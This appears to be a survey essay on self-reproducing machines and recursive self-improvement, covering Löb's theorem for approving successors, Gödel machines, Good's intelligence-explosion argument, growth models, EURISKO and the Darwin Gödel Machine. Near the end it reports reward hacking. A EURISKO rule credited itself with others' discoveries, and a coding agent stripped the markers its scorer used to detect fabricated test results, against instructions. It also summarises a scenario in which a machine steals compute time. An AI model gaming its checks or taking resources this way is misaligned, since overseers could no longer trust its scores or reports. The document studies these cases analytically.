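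The bound is a poor measure of ability. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of nearly a million bits but are useless, whereas a short program may solve hard problems if it runs for long enough. It is also impossible to compute K in general, because there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Doubrovinski proposes measuring self-reproduction by the length of the shortest proof, in a fixed theory, that some machinery can do the job of the object's own machine. People can check proofs mechanically, so they can go through all those below a given length and confirm that none succeeds. However, the measure only concerns replacements that do the same job, not better ones.

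### Where real gains can come from

Neither the simulation argument nor the bound on descriptions accounts for time. Simulating a billion generations may take longer than anyone can wait, while a descendant that already embodies the result can use it at once. New axioms also save time. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding a statement such as Con(T) to T shortens the proofs of some theorems already provable in T, and that no computable function bounds the saving. M₁ may therefore be far more useful than M₀ within a lifetime, although M₀ could eventually print the same theorems.

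The bound does not apply to information from outside. A random toss adds up to one bit, so a thousand tosses can add about a thousand bits, while a closed line would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ generations to add as many. Random bits are worthless until something selects among them, but a measurement can be useful immediately, for instance by showing a constructor that its gripper slips on a certain kind of part. McMullin adds that the way a machine generates conjectures can also vary and undergo selection. A generator that has survived earlier tests tends to produce better guesses, and he thinks knowledge needs something like this to grow fast.

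The remaining source is confidence in stronger axioms. Mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, mostly because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and also because nobody has found a contradiction. They can prove its consistency from other assumptions, but then they have to rely on those. A machine could adopt new axioms on similar grounds, but it could not prove them from the axioms it already had, which is awkward when it has to approve its successor before building it.

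### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

A machine can easily approve a successor as simple as a thermostat, because it can work through everything the successor might do. Approval is harder when the successor will reason its way to actions its parent has not considered, yet finding such actions is the main reason for building a more capable successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action only after proving that it meets their goal, and "tiling" means that each agent can build another of the same general design, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose that the goal is safety and that parent and offspring both reason from T. The parent knows that the offspring will do b only if it has proved that b is safe. To approve the offspring in advance, the parent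 needs to infer from this that b really is safe. For each statement φ of this kind, it must prove from T:

if T proves φ, then φ.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that T can prove anyway. A parent machine that could endorse all its offspring's possible conclusions in advance could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

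Löb's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* obtains sentences like this from the same general scheme as von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves L, it also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because this is what L amounts to.
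2. If T proves L, a machine can check the proof, so T also proves that T proves L.
3. From these two results, if T proves L, then T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. By the assumption, T can go from "T proves φ" to φ. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then φ".
5. That is L itself, so T proves L.
6. By step 3, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, "if T proves φ, then φ" just says that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem.

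A parent can approve an offspring with weaker axioms. Suppose the offspring reasons from axioms T, and the parent reasons from T + Con(T), which adds the axiom that T is consistent. Some claims about a system would be refuted by a single event, such as "the reactor never exceeds this temperature". If such a claim were false, and the system's behaviour could be calculated step by step in T, then calculating as far as the event would prove in T that the claim was false. So if T is consistent, any claim of this kind that can be proved in T is true. The parent can therefore trust the offspring's proofs of such claims.

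This reverses the line of provers. A machine with T₃ can approve one with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀, where the chain ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's obstacle is that these agents can certify only weaker reasoners, much as the machine tools in von Neumann's original puzzle seemed able to make only simpler things.

The obstacle blocks only blanket approval in advance. If the offspring reasons from T and shows the parent each proof before acting, the parent can check the proof and accept its conclusion. But the parent then has to stay and check every proof, which loses much of the benefit of building a faster or more independent successor.

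### Attempts to get round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several partial remedies. One adds an unspecified whole number κ to the axioms. When the offspring proves something about κ, the parent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1, provided κ is greater than zero. This slight change in the conclusion avoids Löb's theorem, and because κ is unspecified, parent and offspring can have identical axioms. However, each such inference uses up one unit of a finite number, so the parent never obtains unrestricted assurance.

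Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed an example in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). An agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed eventually, but it doesn't matter on which day. Each morning it may press the button, or leave it to its successor if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If the agent accepts whatever its successor will prove, it can conclude that the successor will also act only after proving that the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it today. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A designer's rules of trust must prevent this endless postponement while still permitting successors.

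Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced certainty with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. In the long run it becomes confident that its axioms yield no contradiction within any specified computable number of steps, and it gives appropriate weight to its own future probabilities. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because high confidence is not proof. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The work suggests that well-founded trust in a future self is possible in principle, but it does not provide a way to calculate how far an agent should trust a particular successor at a given time.

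### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. He called it a Gödel machine because it reasons about its own code, much as Gödel's sentences refer to themselves. The program runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes.

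The proof searcher looks for a new piece of program together with a proof that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds such a pair, it switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argued that every such rewrite is the best available choice, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The comparison already accounts for the possibility that further searching might turn up a better rewrite.

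That comparison also makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose the machine often sorts lists of 1,000 items by a method that takes a million steps, and finds a method that takes 10,000. Each use saves 990,000 steps, so if the rewrite takes 100 million steps, the total savings exceed that at the 102nd use. Proving that the new method sorts correctly may be routine, but the machine also has to prove that it can expect enough further sorting to make up for the rewrite, and that it wouldn't do better to wait for another improvement. Those are claims about the future, so proving them requires axioms that contain a good model of the world. If the model is wrong, the machine can make a harmful change even when its proof is valid.

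Finding the proof also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs less of its time. If a 40-bit program gets 1/2⁴⁰ of the time, or about a trillionth, and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes around 10¹⁵ steps. At a billion steps a second, this is 13 days. A 60-bit program that needs as many steps would take over 36,000 years. Designers can shorten the search by supplying useful theorems and methods of proof at the outset, but then they have done part of the work.

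Löb's theorem adds a difficulty that faster hardware would not remove. The new version will rewrite itself further based on its own proofs, so the value of switching to it depends partly on how good those rewrites will be. But the old version cannot simply assume that whatever its successor proves from the same axioms is true. The difficulty should matter least when the change is a faster subroutine that gives the same answers, and most when it affects the axioms or the proof searcher, where the largest gains might otherwise be.

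Schmidhuber accepted that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove beneficial, however large the benefit. Later designers of self-improving programs have mostly replaced the proof with tests, which can reveal such improvements but can also pass a change that does harm in cases the tests don't cover.

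## The argument that repeated small improvements become rapid, from 1958

A program that accepts useful changes to itself, after either a proof or a test, can then improve the new version. Several writers have argued that such improvements would speed up until machines far exceeded human intelligence. Some trace this argument to von Neumann, citing either the "explosive" passage in his Illinois lectures or a conversation that Ulam recalled after von Neumann's death.

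### Ulam's recollection

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, and the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam for an article about him. In December Ulam wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he was sending him a first draft. He described it as "written in haste" to meet a deadline and still uncorrected (Ulam, 1957).

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

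Ulam's recollection is one sentence long. He does not date the conversation or say which of them said what, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0.) He does not mention machines that design or build other machines in that sentence, which follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Ulam turns to the theory of automata three pages later and does not connect it with the conversation.

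Von Neumann's own essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) also suggests that he was thinking of technology in general. In it, he worried mainly that weapons, new sources of energy and control over the climate were becoming too powerful for a planet of fixed size.

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made "singularity" a common term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, quoted Ulam's sentence in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann had probably meant normal progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential point. This reading of von Neumann seems right, although Vinge credits him with the word "singularity" more firmly than Ulam's sentence justifies.

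### Good's explosion

The argument about machines that design better machines comes from a lecture that I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, gave at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, to design an even better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years.

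Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a possible route. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed.

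Good's best-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

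This argument is strong for a single step. The first ultraintelligent machine is by definition a much better designer than the people who designed it, so with similar time and resources it should be able to design a machine better than itself. But the definition does not determine how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take, or whether the new machine could do the same.

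Good's wording resembles von Neumann's. His 1959 paper also suggests that no mechanical brain will be very useful until it is close to "the critical size", so that there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having many. Von Neumann had used "critical size" and "explosive" together in Illinois in 1949. However, no document shows that Good took the idea from him:

- The 1959 paper cites von Neumann once, for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components.
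- The 1965 paper has a list of more than a hundred references, none of them to von Neumann. For the intelligence explosion, Good cites only his own earlier writings, the first of which is a book review from 1951.
- The Illinois lectures did not appear in print until 1966.

Good could have read von Neumann's Hixon talk, which was published in 1951 and describes the complexity threshold, or he could have heard about the lectures from someone else. Both men could also have borrowed their vocabulary from nuclear physics. The evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

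### Who credits von Neumann

Later versions of the argument mostly start from Good's. The philosopher David Chalmers, who carefully restated it in 2010, credited Good with the basic argument. Chalmers reasoned that if people create human-level artificial intelligence by a method they can extend, they or their machines will extend the method to make something more intelligent, which will extend it further. This reasoning does not involve self-replicating automata.

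*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also begins with Good's definition. It cites a magazine obituary of von Neumann but none of his own works. It mentions him mainly as a standard of intelligence, in a scenario where people can build millions of machines as intelligent as he was.

The clearest attempt to credit von Neumann is a timeline of early ideas about the risks of artificial intelligence, which Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Muehlhauser quoted the 1948 and 1949 passages on complexity as a "precursor idea" and wrote that the 1949 passage "came very close to articulating" the intelligence explosion. In a survey, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed von Neumann's 1966 book among earlier discussions of the subject.

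"Precursor" is fair if it means only that von Neumann said something similar first. His machines do not redesign themselves, and he did not say the process would get faster. Neither of Muehlhauser's texts contains evidence that Good or anyone else developed the idea of an intelligence explosion from the automata.

### More copies, better copies and shorter generations

An "explosion" of self-replicating machines could mean that the machines increase in number, that they improve, or that each generation takes less time than the last. Von Neumann's design supports these three claims to very different degrees.

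Self-replication directly supports growth in numbers. If every machine makes one copy a year and keeps its own description, one machine becomes 1,024 in ten years, but all of them may be exactly as capable as the first.

The design also allows copies to be better than their parents, because changing the description of D changes the machine that gets built, but the design doesn't supply the better description.

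Von Neumann's design suggests that generations would get longer as the machines became more complicated. In Pesavento's version, the number of steps needed to make a copy is roughly proportional to the square of the tape's length. If each generation's description is 10 percent longer than the last, each copy takes 21 percent longer to make. If the first generation took one year, the tenth would take about five and a half years, and all ten together about 27. This slowdown is specific to machines that move along their tape, and a better design could avoid it. Still, nothing in von Neumann's work suggests that more complicated machines would reproduce faster.

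Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the question of returns. The example also shows how much the length of a generation matters. Each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations. A few neutrons came from slow secondary decays, which lengthened the doubling time to two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same value of k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, roughly 1,200 times as fast.

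### Ten percent at a time

The argument for rapid self-improvement combines better copies with shorter generations. It needs four premises:

1. A system can make a slightly better successor.
2. The successor is also better at making successors.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
4. Nothing else limits the pace.

Suppose the first successor is 10 percent more capable than its parent and takes one year to make. What happens next depends almost entirely on the later premises.

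If each generation takes a year and is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times what it was at the start. It doubles about every seven years and rises 2.6-fold in ten. This is ordinary compound growth, which is gradual even though it reaches almost 14,000-fold after a century.

Now suppose that a machine twice as capable needs half the time to make its successor. The gains are still 10 percent, but the generations take 1 year, 1/1.1 years, 1/1.1² years and so on. The total time is

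1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 1 / (1 − 1/1.1) = 11 years.

Infinitely many generations therefore fit into 11 years. When a generation finishes T years after the start, capability is 11 / (11 − T) times its starting value. That is about 2 times after 5.5 years, 11 times after 10 years, and 110 times after 10.9 years.

No real process can follow this formula to the end. The 101st generation would take 38 minutes and the 201st a sixth of a second. The 401st would take less than a billionth of a second, in which light travels about 26 centimetres, so a signal could hardly cross the machine in the time allowed for designing its successor. The assumptions behind the infinite result must therefore fail before the eleventh year, but the formula doesn't establish how far capability would have risen by then.

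In the remaining case, each gain is only 80 percent of the one before. The gains are then 10 percent, 8 percent, 6.4 percent and so on, and capability approaches

1.1 × 1.08 × 1.064 × … ≈ 1.63.

Every successor is better than its parent, but none is ever twice as capable as the first machine. Shorter generations would make the line approach this limit sooner but would not raise it.

| Assumptions | Capability after ten generations | Time for ten generations | What happens later |
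|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains, constant generations | 2.6-fold | 10 years | Doubles about every 7 years |
| Constant gains, shrinking generations | 2.6-fold | 6.8 years | The formula becomes infinite at 11 years |
| Shrinking gains, constant generations | 1.5-fold | 10 years | Levels off near 1.6-fold |

Capability grows without limit only if the gains add up to infinity, and even then it may grow slowly. If the first generation gains 10 percent, the second half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, the gains add up to infinity, but capability takes about 620 generations to double.

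The three cases start with the same first successor, so an observer could not tell which case a machine belonged to by watching it make one slightly better copy of itself.

### Making and recognising a better successor

Good's argument makes it plausible that a machine far better than its designers could improve on their work. This is harder to defend for a machine that only equals them, because people needed large teams, long experience and many failures to build it. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but he gave no calculation. In a note to his 1962 paper, he considered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He thought it more likely than not that no limit would stop machines from reaching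 the level of gifted people.

A line of machines can improve even if many attempts fail, provided it can recognise the failures. Suppose that six in ten new designs are 10 percent better than their parent and four are 10 percent worse. Over ten attempts, a line that adopts every design typically improves by about 16 percent, while a line that tests each design and goes back to the parent after a failure improves by about 77 percent. The test therefore matters as much as the ability to think of improvements. It also has to change as the machines improve, because a fault that an early test would have caught may take a different form in a more capable successor.

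The next premise is that a better successor is also better at making successors. This can fail even when every machine improves on the last, because a new machine may be faster at arithmetic or better at chess but no better at designing machines. Yudkowsky quotes a later paper in which Chalmers calls the key claim the "proportionality thesis", which holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine of capability 1 can design one of 1.1, the thesis implies that a machine of 1.1 can design one of 1.21, which gives the constant 10 percent gains of the first two cases.

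The thesis is a simple assumption, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true. The next machine may be harder to design than the last, because it has more parts or because its parent has already made the easy improvements. The designer's extra ability then has to outweigh the extra difficulty.

### Diminishing returns

The most common objection is that improvements become harder to find. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes this one of his main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in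 performance.

Yudkowsky calls an extreme form of this view the "intelligence fizzle". If performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, reinvesting the gains is almost useless. In base 10, a million units of work yield a return of 6. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the return to about 6.0000026, and further rounds add almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against such steeply diminishing returns is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each advance in intelligence required exponentially more effort. He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine might do the equivalent. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of evolution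 is "incredibly oversimplified". At most, the comparison is evidence about the route from apes to humans, and returns might still fall sharply above the human level.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent acceleration, because a more capable machine also does more research. What matters is which grows faster, the difficulty of the research or the ability to do it. Economists can express this with a number r, the number of times capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that the machines do all the research, and that their rate of work is proportional to their capability. To double capability again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the machines now work twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling is therefore

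2^(1/r) / 2

times the time needed for the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | The formula becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | One doubling a year |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | Doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8 years and so on |

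Improvements become harder to find in every row of the table, but progress slows down only in the last.

For example, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings in transistor counts, while the 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. This puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, so the statistic Thorstad cites against rapid improvement is compatible with it. The statistic is poor evidence for rapid improvement, though, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research. Bloom and colleagues also found much steeper diminishing returns for the American economy as a whole, and economic output may be a better guide than transistor counts to what people care about.

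Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of analysis to artificial intelligence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether software alone could improve at an accelerating rate if machines took over the research and the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. They considered this plausible because existing estimates suggested that returns to software research might be high enough. Those estimates are uncertain, and some come from narrower fields such as computer vision. The estimates also cover a period when people did the research with rapidly growing computing power. If that growth caused part of the progress, the same research effort would achieve less with a fixed supply of chips.

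### Waiting for experiments

Research requires building and testing new machines as well as thinking, and greater intelligence may not shorten every part of this work. Thorstad argues that one such bottleneck can hold up the whole process, however much the other parts improve.

Suppose the second case is changed so that only design, which takes half of the first year, speeds up in proportion to capability, while building and testing always take six months. Ten generations then take 8.4 years instead of 6.8. The line completes its 14th generation shortly after the 11-year mark, with capability at 3.8 times its starting value instead of infinite. In the long run, each generation takes just over six months, and growth settles at about 21 percent a year.

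However, a bottleneck does not guarantee slow growth. If the part that cannot speed up takes only 1 percent of the first year, or between three and four days, the infinity still disappears, but the line eventually produces almost 100 generations a year. At 10 percent improvement each, that would multiply capability nearly 14,000-fold every year. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how long the bottleneck lasts and whether machines can find a way to avoid it.

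Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving machine could often get around obstacles to its progress. He notes that a rod of neutron-absorbing metal slows a reactor because uranium does nothing to remove it, while an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle. It could begin with improvements that need no new factories, such as rewriting its software or renting (or stealing) time on other computers. In his fastest scenario, these improvements make the machine clever enough to design proteins, which it orders from laboratories that deliver within three days and uses to build faster equipment. The scenario shows how one improvement might lead to another, but each step assumes that the machine's design works in the physical world with little trial and error.

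An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 paper had already raised a similar doubt in a note added to the paper. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a long time, and that people might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that are hard to put into machine language.

Many experiments in artificial intelligence research run on computers, so the question is partly whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily, which would let a growing number of machine researchers keep progress going. Their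 other model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in that model adding one input helped little without adding the other. The data cover only four companies and the two models give very different answers, so the data don't settle the question.

Physical limits are more certain than experimental bottlenecks but less informative. Machines cannot exchange signals faster than light or run without energy, so their capability must have some ceiling. But if that ceiling is 1,000 times the founder's capability, a line in which each generation gains 10 percent and takes less time than the last reaches it at the 73rd generation, within the 11 years. A physical limit greatly weakens the argument only if it is close to the starting point or slows progress long before the machines reach it.

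### Better at what?

All these calculations treat capability as a single number, and the choice of number affects the result. A chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its search speed doubles, although the gains tend to shrink at high speeds. If its speed grows exponentially, its rating therefore rises roughly linearly. Two observers who agree on these facts could still describe the program's progress differently, as explosive if they measure speed or steady if they measure rating.

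The most suitable measure of capability for the self-improvement argument is how quickly a machine can design an acceptable successor. A machine with twice the capability then does the same design work in half the time, as the second case assumes. This measure avoids the need for a general scale of intelligence. Chalmers similarly wrote in 2010 that the argument works for any ability that helps produce more of itself, provided that the other abilities people care about rise with it.

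That proviso is substantial, because a line of machines could become extremely good at designing machines like themselves while gaining little skill at medicine, diplomacy or anything else. Von Neumann's question about evolution had a similar gap, because he left "efficiency" undefined.

Ray's Tierra is a small-scale example. As its programs shrank, they became better at copying themselves, and their generations became shorter. But the improvement had to slow down once there was little code left to remove, and the fastest copiers had not become better at anything else.

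## Programs that improve themselves or their successors, from 1976

Tierra's programs became faster at copying themselves only through random errors and competition. Since the 1970s, researchers have also written programs that devise and test changes to their own rules or code. An early attempt grew out of AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University to explore elementary mathematics.

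### AM and its fixed rules

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. It kept a list of possible tasks, with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the one with the strongest reasons. A task could be to look for examples of a concept, check them for a pattern, or define a new concept.

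One rule was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a looser version may be more interesting. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length as", which is the beginning of the idea of number. Another rule was to consider the cases with extreme results for any operation whose results have an order. For the operation that finds a number's divisors, these include the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are essentially the primes.

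AM also arrived at multiplication and conjectured that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes. It could not prove theorems, and Lenat wrote that it discovered no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own.

AM could add new concepts but not new rules, so it explored number theory with rules Lenat had written before it reached that field. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its inability to find new rules for the fields it opened up. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no "automated super-mathematicians" followed.

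### EURISKO and its changing rules

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could alter its own rules. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored each rule in the same format as any other concept, so rules could examine and modify other rules. It once generalised a successful rule by replacing an "and" in the conditions with an "or". The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, became permanent.

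EURISKO's most striking success was in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat encoded the game as 146 new concepts and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle against 20 ships, four exchanges of fire left EURISKO with 46 ships and the opponent with one. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships won in 1982.

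EURISKO had found loopholes in the game's rules, and Lenat did not claim that it had learned anything about real naval design. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat also did much of the selecting. The work took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, he removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved 60 percent of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40 percent, and he thought that neither could have won alone.

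EURISKO's rules could also inflate their own ratings. One rule that the program generated soon had almost the highest possible usefulness rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared. Because rules could change any safeguard he put in the program, he had to set aside a small section of code that they could not modify.

Lenat attributed both AM's early success and EURISKO's difficulties to how the code they altered was written. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. This became less common as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Altering rules almost always produced nonsense, because many contained more than a page of code. EURISKO began to produce useful rules after Lenat divided its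 existing rules into many small labelled parts, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

EURISKO could also improve the way it generated variations. In a simulation of evolving animals, it recorded which changes, such as thicker fur and more fat, tended to succeed together, and then made them together. Lenat reported that evolution was rapid under such rules but made almost no progress with purely random mutations. This is a small example of McMullin's point that a machine's way of generating conjectures can improve.

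However, these gains show little sign of having kept building on one another. Many of the fleet-design rules applied only to one year's version of one game. In about 500 hours of mathematics, EURISKO found 11 valuable new rules, but none was powerful in set theory or number theory. Its attempts to change its own control code always caused bugs. Each new field also needed its own set of labelled parts, and EURISKO was only beginning to create these itself.

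Nobody established which of these problems mattered most. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Large language models make it much easier to alter code without breaking it, because they can rewrite a whole page for a stated purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used them to build a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model run commands and change files. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the system relies on tests instead of proofs. It works as follows:

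1. The system chooses a parent from an archive. At first the archive holds one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the strongest agents get the longest tests.
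5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The chance of choosing a parent depends on its score a, from 0 to 1, and on the number n of working offspring it already has. It is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it. Mediocre agents therefore have a chance to lead to better ones. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

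After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The full-set result is the better guide, because picking the best of many agents on a small sample favours lucky ones. Useful changes included viewing selected lines of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

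Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

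The argument for rapid self-improvement requires that better agents are also better at making successors. When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so almost two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on later agents being better at making changes. Later agents do seem to have become better at it, since the full system gained 11 more points and 51 percent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the first agent made all the changes.

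This evidence is limited. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the other versions. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version in which the first agent made all the changes cost $10,000, so the budgets were not equal. It is unknown whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

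Some of the improvements also helped with other language models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent. But on Polyglot, the best agent's advantage shrank to just over one percentage point when the researchers switched to either of two other models.

In a separate experiment, one agent clearly cheated. The agents' task was to stop the language model from inventing test results instead of running the tests, as it sometimes did. The scoring program detected invented results using markers that each agent's code added whenever it really used a tool. The cheating agent removed these markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program could no longer detect invented results and gave it a perfect score after only two changes. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents,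 and found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Lenat had dealt with the same kind of problem when a EURISKO rule credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

The agents could not change the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later work because it requires so much computing. The fixed model limits how far the agents can improve. Zhang and colleagues also assumed agents that do better on programming tasks would be better at improving themselves.

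Later systems relax some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers all of an agent's descendants when choosing what to develop further. This is closer to what the argument requires, because the highest-scoring agent is not necessarily the best parent.

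### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

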